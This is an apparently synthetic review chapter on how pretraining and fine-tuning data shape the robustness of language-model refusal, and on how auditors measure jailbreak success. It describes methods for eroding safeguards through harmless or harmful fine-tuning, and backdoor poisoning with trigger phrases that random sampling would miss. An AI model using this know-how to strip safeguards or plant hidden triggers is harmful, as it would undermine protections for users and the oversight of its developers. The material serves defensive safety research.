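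Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, describe the damage as gradual drift. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples and tracked its parameters, which moved steadily in the direction that training on harmful data would take them and hardly at all in the direction of safety training. Most of the movement came early, while most of the loss of safety came later, so refusal may withstand some drift before it collapses. The two directions are not fully comparable, because the harmful one came from supervised fine-tuning and the safe one from DPO, so some of the drift may be what any supervised fine-tuning produces.

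*Safety Offset Learning* examines how training examples change a model's existing behavior. If a model wrongly refuses a harmless request and the training response answers it, the model learns to replace a refusal with an answer, and this can spread to harmful requests. The paper compares two harmless datasets whose prompts the original model refused 91% and 94% of the time. After training, the attack success rate was 69% with one dataset and 5% with the other. In the second, a superficial pattern in the prompts let the model fit the data without refusing less in general. Each figure comes from a single run, but the gap is very large.

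Someone who wants to remove a model's safeguards can exploit these weaknesses. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that even a minimal amount of deliberately harmful fine-tuning data can substantially weaken refusal. Yoon, Jeung and colleagues, in *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs*, found that preference pairs with entirely harmless content can have the same effect.

The same mechanism poses a problem for honest developers, because the usual way to reduce over-refusal is to train a model on answers to harmless requests it wrongly refuses. Adding refusals of similarly worded harmful requests, as WildJailbreak does, probably limits the risk, since the model can't fit both kinds of example by refusing all requests less often.

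## Changing what a model reads in pretraining

The same harmless fine-tuning data can severely weaken refusal in one model and barely affect it in another. One possible reason is that the models were pretrained on different text before they learned to refuse. To test this, researchers have to change the pretraining data and repeat pretraining, which is much harder than repeating SFT or DPO.

The size of the corpus is one obstacle. Olmo 3's preference data has about 260,000 pairs, while its main pretraining phase used 5.9 trillion tokens. The computation required is another obstacle. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) needed up to 12 hours on 16 H100 processors to pretrain a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 to 26 billion tokens. Computation grows roughly in proportion to both parameters and tokens, so repeating the main pretraining phase of the 7-billion-parameter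 Olmo 3 at that rate would take around 300,000 processor-hours. Most controlled experiments therefore use small models and far less text.

Later training can also hide the effects of pretraining data. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of a web corpus, then gave them the same kind of safety fine-tuning. Attack success rates were then low and about the same for all the models, so an auditor testing them at this stage would have found little difference. After further fine-tuning on school mathematics, the rate was 38.8% for the model pretrained on ordinary web text and about 8% for the one whose pretraining data had the most safety changes.

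### Six models that looked alike

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, designed an experiment around this kind of hidden difference. They took a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 checkpoint that had read about 49 billion tokens and made six copies, or branches. Each branch read another 500 million tokens of a single kind of text:

- ordinary web pages
- web pages chosen with a different quality filter
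- writing about values and how AI models should behave
- safety text, which presents harmful scenarios and unsafe draft answers along with critiques or revisions
- mathematical web pages
- synthetic educational text.

All six branches then went through the same SFT on 100,000 examples, including some safety data, and the same DPO on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. After SFT, the web-text and safety-text branches differed by only about one percentage point in refusal, general ability and instruction following. No branch's refusal rate differed significantly from the safety-text branch's.

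To measure what DPO did next, the researchers defined *refusal erosion* as the drop in a branch's refusal rate *R* on harmful requests:

$$E(c) = R(c \text{ after SFT}) - R(c \text{ after DPO})$$

The *protection* that a branch gained from its last 500 million tokens is then its erosion compared with that of the web-text branch:

$$P(c) = E(\text{web}) - E(c)$$

Averaged over three benchmarks, the web-text branch refused 89.5% of harmful requests after SFT and lost 32.2 points during DPO, ending at 57.3%. The safety-text branch started at 88.2%, lost 24.0 points and ended at 64.2%. Its protection, the difference between the two losses, is 8.2 points. The final rates differ by only 6.9 points because the safety-text branch started 1.3 points lower.

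| Benchmark | Erosion, web text | Erosion, safety text | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest, harmful prompts | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

About two thirds of the average protection comes from XSTest, which has only 200 harmful prompts. The researchers removed test prompts that also appeared in the sources of the safety text, including about a fifth of the BeaverTails prompts. They counted refusals by searching for set phrases, but the results matched the WildGuard classifier's on 97–99% of responses.

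Across three random seeds for SFT and DPO, the protection varied by only 0.9 points. But all three seeds started from the same six branches, so this figure leaves out any chance effect of the extra pretraining. A branch trained separately, with one pass over the safety text instead of 2.3, gave similar results, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

### What the protection depends on

The kind of text mattered, though less clearly than the comparison of two branches suggests. The second set of web pages and the mathematical text gave no protection. The writing about values contained more refusal phrases than the safety text did, yet its effect was inconsistent across the benchmarks, so the safety text probably did not work by giving the model refusals to copy. The results for synthetic educational text are harder to explain. It gave strong protection on XSTest but little on AdvBench,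 and the final refusal rate in its branch did not differ significantly from the rate in the safety-text branch. With only three seeds, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference, but text about harm may not be the only kind that helps.

Order made a large difference in two more branches, which were trained on both the safety text and the second set of web pages, in opposite orders. During DPO, refusal fell by an average of 20.9 points in the branch trained on the safety text last and 35.9 points in the branch trained on it first. The latter drop was slightly larger than that of the branch trained only on ordinary web pages.

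The effect also appeared when Lu and colleagues replaced DPO with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers to an arithmetic task, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both branches learned the task about equally well, with 59.4% and 58.7% of answers correct, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web-text branch and 6.1 points in the safety-text branch. On a second arithmetic task, the losses were 18.2 and 10.5 points. Neither task involves safety, so the loss of refusal was a side effect of the training.

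They then repeated the DPO comparison on Pythia-1B, a model from another family. The web-text branch lost 25.3 points and the safety-text branch lost 10.5. The Pythia branches were less well matched, since the safety-text branch refused almost five points less often after SFT, but it still ended about ten points ahead.

The protection faded when the same 500 million tokens came later in pretraining and so made up a smaller share of the data the model had been trained on.

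| Tokens read beforehand | Size of the window relative to them | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 4 trillion | 0.0125% | 0.5 points |

These figures include the overlapping test prompts, so the first is 9.1 rather than 8.2. The middle result varied by 4.5 points between seeds and could easily be zero. Cutting the window to 5 million tokens at the earliest checkpoint also nearly eliminated the protection, which suggests that the share matters, not just how far pretraining has gone. For Olmo 3, 1% of the main pretraining phase would be 59 billion tokens. Its mid-training stage is larger than that, so the text in it might affect how well refusal survives DPO, but the experiment is too small to show whether it does.

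The branch with the safety text also refused more harmless requests on OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, and scored 0.9 points lower on tests of general ability. The two branches' responses differed at most weakly in harmfulness, as measured by WildGuard. The safety text seems to have preserved a general tendency to refuse, which is less useful than refusing harmful requests specifically. The harmful test requests were plainly worded, so the experiment does not measure resistance to jailbreaks.

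The main lesson for an auditor is that the harm done by preference data may depend on what the model was trained on earlier. Xiao and Aranguri traced a loss of refusal in OLMo 2 to certain preference pairs, and removing those pairs fixed most of it. The same pairs might have done less damage to a checkpoint trained on different text just before SFT. An auditor can't detect this from attribution scores for the DPO data, because those scores hold the starting checkpoint fixed. The researchers could not find the difference inside the model either. DPO changed the parameters of both branches by almost exactly the same amount, and a probe for refusal did not cleanly separate them.

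### Removing dangerous knowledge

Pretraining data can also affect how useful a jailbreak is to an attacker. If a model never learned about a dangerous subject, it might comply with a request and still give a useless answer.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on 550 billion tokens. They tried to keep the models from learning biology with possible harmful uses, and measured that knowledge with relatively harmless exam questions on related topics. A keyword list cleared about 92% of the documents, and the strictest filter deleted the rest. A milder version, used in the last 50 billion tokens, sent the flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

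The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects, but no better than chance on the harder form of the biology test. They also resisted relearning the subject during 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Defences that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. However, the filtered models could still use a passage containing the answer when the prompt included one.

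Later work supports the main result. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites two studies, including *Deep Ignorance*, in which reversing the effects of filtering took orders of magnitude more fine-tuning than reversing those of methods applied after pretraining. The other study also found that, up to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering reduced performance on the removed subject more in larger models.

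None of this shows that filtering makes refusal more robust. O'Brien and colleagues did not give their models chat training, so there was no trained refusal to break. They also tested models from *Safety Pretraining* and found that the filtered versions did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that precise facts come from a small set of documents, so removing those documents can keep a model from learning the facts. A willingness to answer harmful requests requires no particular fact, and a model could learn it from almost any text in which people answer questions. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also treats filtering to remove dangerous capabilities and to change a model's character or motives as separate lines of research.

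In practice, filtering may not target either closely. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, personal data and not-safe-for-work material from a pretraining corpus and leaves detection of individual harms to future training.

### Filtering, rewriting and adding safety text

*Safety Pretraining* is the most direct test of whether pretraining data can make refusal last. Maini and colleagues used classifiers to rate web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). They first rewrote moderately harmful documents as educational text that explains the danger. They then turned the most harmful ones into conversations in which someone refuses a harmful request, and later into articles about why such requests are wrong. They also inserted a warning tag at random points in harmful text. The table gives attack success rates after safety fine-tuning and further fine-tuning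 on mathematics.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only documents rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Documents rated 0, plus rewritten harmful ones | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning tags | about 8% |

Filtering alone made the result slightly worse. The researchers infer that a model never exposed to harmful text does not learn how to respond to it. That is possible, but a five-point rise is weak evidence because Cao and colleagues found much larger gaps between fine-tuning runs that differed only in random seed. The drop from 43.8% to 20.0% is more convincing because each addition lowered the rate further. It also fits Lu and colleagues' finding that text about harm and how to respond to it can help refusal survive later training.

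Part of the benefit in the last row comes from changing how the model generates its answers. The tags are designed to work with SafeBeam, a text generation method that repeatedly discards the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to a warning tag. The model still had to learn the tags early. When the researchers introduced them only during fine-tuning, the attack success rate was around 30%.

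*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used the same data to study timing. Models began reading the rewritten text and refusals after 0%, 20% or 60% of 600 billion tokens, and read only safe text before that. Another model, which read only safe text throughout, was the least safe at the end of pretraining with ordinary text generation, while starting at 20% or 60% worked best. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at 20% was best. With SafeBeam, starting at 0% was best both before and after fine-tuning.

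This is compatible with the finding that safety text has to come last, because once Sam and colleagues introduced the safety text, they kept it in the mix until the end of pretraining. They varied how early it started, while Lu and colleagues varied whether it was there at the end. A later start also meant less safety text in total, though with ordinary generation the safest models were not the ones trained on the most. Under GCG, the automated jailbreak attack, timing made no noticeable difference with ordinary generation. With SafeBeam, the models trained on safety text from the 20% or 60% point resisted the attack better.

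### Harmful answers from harmless text

Even perfect filtering might not be enough, because a model can combine harmless facts into a harmful answer. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Beyond Safe Data* with an artificial world of drugs and their effects, where they controlled all the training data for a 135-million-parameter model. The model was allowed to describe a drug's effects, including dangerous ones, since patients need to know about side effects, but it was supposed to refuse to name a drug that would cause a given harm.

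The researchers deleted every pretraining sentence that went from a harmful effect to its cause, so an auditor who searched the filtered corpus for harmful instructions would have found none. The model still learned to connect effects to causes from sentences that went from cause to effect. It complied with 30.6% of harmful requests when an attack supplied the start of its answer, and with 43.2% after harmless fine-tuning. Rewriting the effect-to-cause sentences as warnings instead of deleting them raised these rates to 43.0% and 62.0%. Deleting every mention of a harmful effect brought both rates close to zero but reduced accuracy on safe questions from 73% to 54%.

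In a parallel case from image generation, *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that models trained on no unsafe images still produced some, apparently by combining elements of safe ones. Fine-tuning on only safe images then raised the rate of unsafe output in every condition tested.

Li, Tang and colleagues instead insert a short label, "safe" or "unsafe", after each passage of up to about 100 words, so that the model learns to classify what it has just written and stop if it is unsafe. In the artificial world, this cut the two rates to 7.6% and 2.2% without reducing accuracy. The method also made a 1.7-billion-parameter model, pretrained on 100 billion tokens of real web text, more resistant to jailbreaks than an ordinary model or the one from *Safety Pretraining*.

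However, the protection against fine-tuning depended on the developer mixing some of the original SFT examples into customers' data and prompting the model to begin with a verdict. Without both measures, the attack success rate after fine-tuning on harmful data rose from 7.0% to 79.5%, and the rate after fine-tuning on harmless data rose from zero to 20.8%. Anyone who downloads a model's parameters can leave out these measures, so the method would do little to protect an open model from deliberate tampering.

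### When harmful text makes later training work better

There is some evidence that a moderate amount of harmful text in pretraining is useful. Li, Chen and colleagues pretrained 1-billion-parameter Olmo models on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abusive language. The 4chan text made up 0% to 25% of the total, and they trained two models on each mixture.

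They then tried to make the models less toxic with SFT, DPO, and activation steering, which pushes a model away from toxicity as it generates text. The table gives the average toxicity of responses to one set of prompts, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Treatment after pretraining | No forum text | 10% forum text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
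| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on forum text was more toxic than the one trained without it before any treatment, but less toxic after every treatment. The difference after treatment was small for SFT and large for DPO and steering. The benefit of steering peaked at 10% forum text and shrank at higher proportions. The researchers think that training on more toxic language makes a model represent toxicity more distinctly, so later training can suppress it without disturbing much else. Probes for toxicity were indeed more accurate in a model trained on 25% forum text, though only by about one percentage point on average.

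Strong steering made the model that had read forum text noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Weak steering did not, and it reduced that model's toxicity further than strong steering reduced the other model's.

The evidence on jailbreaks is much weaker. GCG succeeded on 80% of 200 AdvBench requests against the model pretrained without forum text and 82% against the model pretrained with it. With strong steering, the rates fell to 46% and 38.5%. This 7.5-point gap is 15 requests, small enough to be chance. The test did not measure DPO's effect on jailbreaks, and producing toxic language is a different problem from complying with harmful requests.

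Taken with *Deep Ignorance*, these results suggest that a developer should not treat all harmful text alike. Deleting detailed technical material can keep a model from learning it, but deleting every example of abuse may leave the model with a poorer idea of what abuse is, which could make it harder to train the model to avoid it.

### Rare documents and random samples

All the changes so far affected a substantial share of the text, usually 1% or more, but planted documents can have an effect at far lower concentrations. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, planting documents meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest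 models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

A random sample would almost certainly miss them. The largest model read 260 billion tokens, which is 260 million documents if the average document has 1,000 tokens. A sample of 10,000 documents would have about a 1% chance of including even one of the 250. For a 95% chance, an auditor would have to read about 3.1 million documents. In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, they would have to read about 71 million, assuming that 250 documents would still be enough at that scale. The auditor would also have to recognise the document as suspicious.

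Souly and colleagues found the same pattern for compliance with harmful requests as for gibberish. They planted examples in fine-tuning data to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply whenever a trigger was present. Success depended mainly on the number of planted examples, not their share of the data, and the model still refused harmful requests without the trigger. It is less clear whether a similar weakness planted in pretraining would survive safety training. In a separate experiment with a trigger that made a model switch languages, further pretraining on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

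A retraining test will also miss a hidden trigger if none of the test prompts contains it, because the attack success rate will be about the same with and without the planted documents. Attribution has a similar problem, since it needs an example of the bad behaviour to trace. An auditor who suspects planted data would do better to search the whole corpus for unusual phrases that recur in otherwise unrelated documents, though this could miss triggers made of ordinary words.

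## Repeating a training run to separate data from chance

In a retraining test, researchers train models on different data and attribute any difference between the models to the data, but some of that difference may be due to chance. They can only measure how much by training on the same data more than once, which few can afford to do for pretraining.

In October 2026, Chang and colleagues published what they believe is the first such test for jailbreaks. They avoided most of the computing by starting from DataDecide, for which Ai2 had already pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model three times on each of 25 datasets. The datasets are general corpora that differ in source, filtering and deduplication, and each run covers 100 billion tokens. Repeating one of these runs took the researchers about 745 hours of processor time on H200s. At that rate, all 75 runs would have taken about 56,000 hours.

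Each of the 75 base models went through the same post-training twice: SFT on Tülu 3's data, then DPO on OLMo 2's preference data. The two versions differ only in the order of the examples. Each of the 150 models answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. WildJailbreak's test set supplied 2,000 of the prompts. The other 1,212 came from HarmBench, each combining one of 300 harmful requests with one of 91 human-written attack templates. The WildGuard classifier labelled the refusals.

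Each model has a profile of 3,212 attack success rates, one per prompt. The researchers compared profiles by their correlation, which is 1 if two models' rates rise and fall together perfectly from prompt to prompt and 0 if they are unrelated.

### Correcting for sampling noise

Twenty responses give only a rough estimate of how often a model complies with a prompt. If the true rate is one half, a sample of 20 will contain fewer than 8 or more than 12 compliant responses about a quarter of the time. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sampled four models repeatedly on 876 plainly worded harmful requests. The outcome (refusal, partial help or compliance) changed at least once on 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model. This kind of noise lowers the correlation between two profiles, even if the models are identical.

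Chang and colleagues removed its effect with a correction that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904. It requires each model's *reliability*, which is how closely a second set of 20 responses per prompt would reproduce the first profile. To estimate this, they split the 20 responses into two halves of ten and calculated the correlation *h* between the halves. Because ten responses are noisier than 20, they then adjusted the result upwards:

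$$\rho = \frac{2h}{1+h}$$

The corrected correlation between models *a* and *b* is their raw correlation *r* divided by the geometric mean of their reliabilities:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a \rho_b}}$$

For models trained on one of the datasets, the average raw correlation was 0.930 between models that shared a pretraining run, and reliabilities ranged from 0.935 to 0.953. If the halves correlate at 0.896 for both models in a pair, each reliability is 1.792/1.896, or 0.945, and the corrected correlation is 0.930/0.945, or 0.984. Sampling noise therefore accounts for most of the raw correlation's shortfall from 1. For models from different runs on the same dataset, the same correction raises the raw correlation only from 0.767 to 0.812, so most of the shortfall there reflects a real difference between the models.

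### Which jailbreaks work

The table compares pairs of models by what they share. A jailbreak counts as reliable on a model if it works at least nine times in ten. The last column gives the chance that two attack templates whose success rates differ by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model rank in the opposite order on the other.

| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Reliable jailbreak is also reliable on the other model | Order of two templates reverses |
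|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| Dataset only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

Sharing a dataset raised the correlation by 0.032, and sharing a run raised it by another 0.173, 5.4 times as much. The order of the three correlations was the same for all 25 datasets. Before the experiment, Chang and colleagues had predicted that the dataset would matter at least as much as the run.

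The most successful template was the same in 67% of model pairs that shared a training run, but in only 27% of pairs that shared just a dataset. Still, the correlation of 0.811 is high, and strong jailbreaks usually carry over between runs. On the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model, a model from another run on the same data complied only about 7% less often.

Much of this agreement comes from templates that work on nearly every model and requests that nearly every model refuses. When the researchers subtracted the average effect of each template and each request from the HarmBench results, the correlation was still 0.946 for models that shared a run, but fell to 0.421 for models that shared only a dataset. The strong attacks are thus largely the same across runs, but the specific combinations of template and request that work vary much more.

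These details are distinctive enough to identify a run. Given a model's profile, the researchers picked out the other model from the same run among 75 candidates every time, and 98% of the time with only 50 random prompts. They identified the dataset behind an unfamiliar run for 24 of 50 models, where guessing would get two right. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *One Leak Away* that fine-tuned models inherit jailbreak weaknesses from the model they started from.

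Runs differ partly in how strongly each prompt activates refusal inside the model. Chang and colleagues took pairs of models from different runs on the same dataset and measured each prompt's activation along each model's refusal direction. They then set one model's value on each prompt to match the other's. Changing this one number per prompt closed about half the gap between the correlation of profiles from different runs and the correlation of profiles from a shared run. Giving the values to the wrong prompts made the profiles less similar.

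### A run that cannot be repeated exactly

Random choices in training depend on a *seed*, a number that starts the random number generator. In DataDecide, the seed sets both the initial parameter values and the order of the data. If those were the only sources of chance, reusing a model's seed would recreate the model.

To test this, the researchers repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed. The average correlation between models from the original and the two repeats was 0.844. On the same dataset, it was 0.814 for models from runs with different seeds and 0.985 for models from the same run. Reusing the seed therefore made up less than a fifth of the difference between those last two figures. In two further runs, sharing only the initial values or only the data order produced no detectable increase in the correlation.

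Training runs with the same seed probably differ because processors working in parallel don't always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding. In a short test, runs with the same seed differed slightly after one training step. By the end of a full run, the distance between the parameters of the original and those of a same-seed repeat was 94% of the distance between the original and a run with a different seed.

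The counterfactual definition of a cause requires everything except the data to stay the same, and even a fixed seed doesn't achieve that in pretraining. Post-training is much more repeatable. The researchers post-trained 12 models a second time from the same base models with the same order of examples, changing only how they divided the work among processors. The corrected correlation between the old and new versions averaged 0.9999.

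Changing the order of the examples does affect refusal rates, however. Starting from one SFT checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B, the researchers ran DPO three times with the same pairs in different orders. Refusal rates differed by up to 6.3 points on WildJailbreak prompts and 5.7 on HarmBench jailbreaks. An auditor who edits preference data and sees a change of this size in a single run can't tell whether the edit caused it.

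### How often a model complies

Two models could each comply with 30% of the prompts without complying with any of the same ones. The correlation measures only how compliance varies across prompts, so it would still be 1 if one model complied exactly ten percentage points more often than the other on every prompt.

The dataset had a larger influence on a model's average attack success rate. Chang and colleagues attributed 49% of the variation in this rate between models to the dataset, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the order of the post-training examples. These shares are imprecise because there were only 25 datasets, and the 95% interval for the dataset's share runs from 12% to 70%.

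These shares also depend on the judge. With Qwen3Guard instead of WildGuard, the dataset's share dropped to 23% and the run's rose to 49%. There is no good reason to dismiss this result, since Qwen3Guard was correct about 60% of the time when the two judges disagreed on responses that people had also labelled. The pretraining data probably does affect how often a model complies, but the evidence doesn't establish that it matters more than the run. For refusals of harmless prompts, the run clearly mattered more under WildGuard, where its share was 72% and the dataset's was 12%.

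### Changing the safety data

All 150 models learned to refuse from Tülu 3's safety data. In an appendix, Chang and colleagues replaced those 110,800 examples with the same number from other public safety datasets, including BeaverTails and two collections from NVIDIA. They kept the same number of refusals of harmful prompts and left the DPO data unchanged, then repeated post-training on the three base models from one pretraining dataset.

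The run mattered about as much among the new models as it had before. Models that shared a run correlated at 0.966, and those that shared only the pretraining dataset correlated at 0.788. Comparing models with different safety data is more revealing.

| What the two models share | All jailbreak prompts | WildJailbreak | HarmBench jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run and Tülu 3 safety data | 0.985 | 0.987 | 0.983 |
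| Tülu 3 safety data, but not the run | 0.814 | 0.854 | 0.773 |
| Run, but not the safety data | 0.558 | 0.390 | 0.821 |
| Neither | 0.470 | 0.339 | 0.684 |

Changing the safety data altered which jailbreaks succeeded far more than changing the run did, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They now limit their conclusion about runs to models with the same post-training, so their headline claim that jailbreaks depend more on the run than on "data" applies only to pretraining data.

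Almost all of the effect comes from WildJailbreak prompts. On HarmBench jailbreaks, models that shared a run still resembled each other more than models that shared only safety data. This is probably because Tülu 3's safety data contains about 50,000 WildJailbreak training examples, which came from the same process as the test prompts, and the replacement data contains none. Safety data may therefore strongly influence how a model responds to the styles of prompt it covers, while responses to other styles depend more on the run.

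The average attack success rate fell from 49% to 25% in the models trained without the WildJailbreak examples, though the researchers had expected it to rise. Without WildJailbreak's harmless requests in their training data, these models may refuse more prompts worded like jailbreaks, whether harmful or harmless. The comparison used only harmful prompts, so it can't show whether over-refusal increased.

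The run was still detectable after this change. Using all the prompts, the researchers matched all 12 models with the replacement safety data, including six from two other pretraining datasets, to the correct run among 75. But the margins were thin, and with 50 prompts only 14% of matches were correct.

The result is encouraging for an auditor because the part of the data that is easier to change had more influence on which jailbreaks worked. But the experiment tried only one replacement, mostly on one pretraining dataset, so the effect could be much larger or smaller with other safety data.

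### How many runs an audit needs

An auditor might train one model on each of two pretraining datasets to find out which dataset makes models easier to jailbreak. Chang and colleagues simulated this for every pair of datasets, using every choice of one model from each. In 23.4% of these comparisons, the two datasets ranked in the opposite order from when all six models per dataset were averaged. This fell to 14.8% for datasets whose averages differed by at least two points.

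The reason is that chance differences between models are about as large as the differences between datasets. The standard deviation of the attack success rate was 3.5 points between datasets, 2.7 between runs on the same dataset and 2.1 between orders of the post-training examples. If an auditor averages over *n* runs, each post-trained *m* times, the standard error of a dataset's average is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{2.7^2}{n} + \frac{2.1^2}{nm}}$$

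With one model, this is √(7.29 + 4.41), or about 3.4 points. The table gives the published values, which use unrounded inputs.

| Pretraining runs per dataset | Post-trained once | Post-trained twice | Post-trained four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.44 | 3.11 | 2.93 |
| 2 | 2.43 | 2.20 | 2.07 |
| 3 | 1.99 | 1.79 | 1.69 |

Repeating only the post-training cannot bring the error below 2.7 points, because every version shares the peculiarities of the same pretraining run. Three pretraining runs bring the error to about two points, and reaching one point would take 12. The error in the difference between two datasets is √2 times as large, so with three runs on each, the difference would have to be about 5.5 points to stand out clearly from chance.

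Larger effects need fewer runs to distinguish from chance. *DACE* (2026) repeated a safety-training method three times on a 7-billion-parameter model, and the main safety gains were ten to a hundred times the spread between repeats. The paper treated small differences in other scores as noise. The usual error bars don't help with this judgement, because they reflect only the limited number of test questions. In a study of language ability, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that the variation between training runs was about twice as large as those error bars.

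The amount of chance variation can also depend on the data. *No Safe Dose* trained five image generators on data with 1.21% unsafe images and five on data with none. The training seed accounted for 6% of the variation in unsafe output in the first group and 55% in the second. The difference between the groups was still clear, but an auditor who measured the variation only in the first group would have underestimated it in the second.

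The number of pretraining runs an audit needs also depends on its question. To explain why one released model fails, an auditor can start from that model's checkpoint and repeat only the later training. To show that a dataset makes models vulnerable in general, the auditor needs several base models. Tracing failures that recur across runs would also help, because these are less likely to be due to chance in a single run. On average, 6.8% of the jailbreak prompts worked reliably on all six models trained on the same dataset.

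### Judge errors, model size and a single family

WildGuard often misclassified refusals of jailbreak prompts as compliance. In a sample that two of the researchers labelled by hand, it labelled 55% of responses as compliant, while the researchers labelled 30% as compliant. Correcting for this lowers the average attack success rate across the 150 models from 52.8% to 27.8%.

Such errors could also inflate the correlation between models that share a run, because those models write similar responses and the judge may make the same mistakes on them. To check, the two researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models. Sharing a run raised the uncorrected correlation by 0.156 under their labels and by 0.203 under WildGuard's. The 95% interval for the first figure is 0.036 to 0.294, so the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

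The models are also small. Sharing a run raised the corrected correlation by 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. Extrapolating a decline from these figures would be risky, because the smallest models complied with most prompts and so had less variation to compare. Testing larger models would take a lot of computing time. Chang and colleagues cite an earlier project in which each pretraining run of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 hours on A100 processors.

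Finally, every model came from DataDecide and went through the SFT and DPO stages of the Tülu 3 recipe. The 25 datasets derive from only five groups of sources, and they vary in ways that matter for general ability, such as how strictly they filter web pages. The one dataset that stood out keeps only the 3% of documents that a classifier rated most educational. Its models' average correlation with models from other datasets was 0.647, while every other dataset's was at least 0.748. Deliberate changes to the data might have an even larger effect. Lu and colleagues found that safety text in the last 1% of pretraining helped refusal survive DPO. The small average effect found across these ordinary corpora may therefore understate what a corpus designed for safety could do.

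## What prompt-level red-teaming shows and how it compares

Chance differences between training runs matter less to someone who only wants to know whether jailbreaks work on one finished model. Prompt-level red-teaming tests this by searching for prompts that succeed, without looking at the training data. The developer's staff, contractors, government testers or outside researchers may do the searching. They may also use an automated attacker, usually another language model, which can try thousands of prompts.

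### What an attack success rate measures

A red team needs only one working jailbreak to show that a model can fail. Measuring how often it fails is harder, as *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains. The paper treats an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability that depends on what counts as success, which harmful requests the testers use, and the conditions of the attack, including the number of tries.

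The number of tries has a particularly large effect. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each try, the chance of at least one success in *K* independent tries is

$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues took 392 from a published comparison of two attacks with reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The first attack generated 392 responses to each request and submitted the most promising one, while the second generated only one.

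They also sent plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with a setting that made its responses more random. The model complied at least once with 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best jailbreak against the same model had an 88% success rate with about 50 tries per request. The studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but repeated attempts may explain much of the success that seems to come from clever wording.

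The judge's errors can also distort a comparison. Let α be the true attack success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of safe responses that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \mathrm{FPR} \cdot (1 - \alpha)$$

Suppose two models each comply with half of harmful requests, and the judge classifies about 80% of each model's responses correctly. For the first model, the judge recognises 76% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of safe ones, which gives a measured compliance rate of 46%. For the second, it recognises 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 30% of safe ones, which gives a rate of 60%. The second model looks much less safe, although the two are equally safe. Testers therefore need to check the judge separately on each model and each kind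 of attack.

Red-teaming results can mislead when the test requests aren't clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests about political activity from a published set of 160 supposedly harmful ones. Answering would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. The study that introduced the set had reported attack success rates of over 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

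Even an accurate rate counts a trivial lapse the same as a dangerous one. Anthropic has drafted a scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks. The grade depends on how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort a working attack takes, and how easily others could find the technique. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest grade, whatever its other scores. An auditor deciding which failure to trace through the training data could use similar criteria, since the most frequent failure may not be the most important.

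### What testers found in 2025 and 2026

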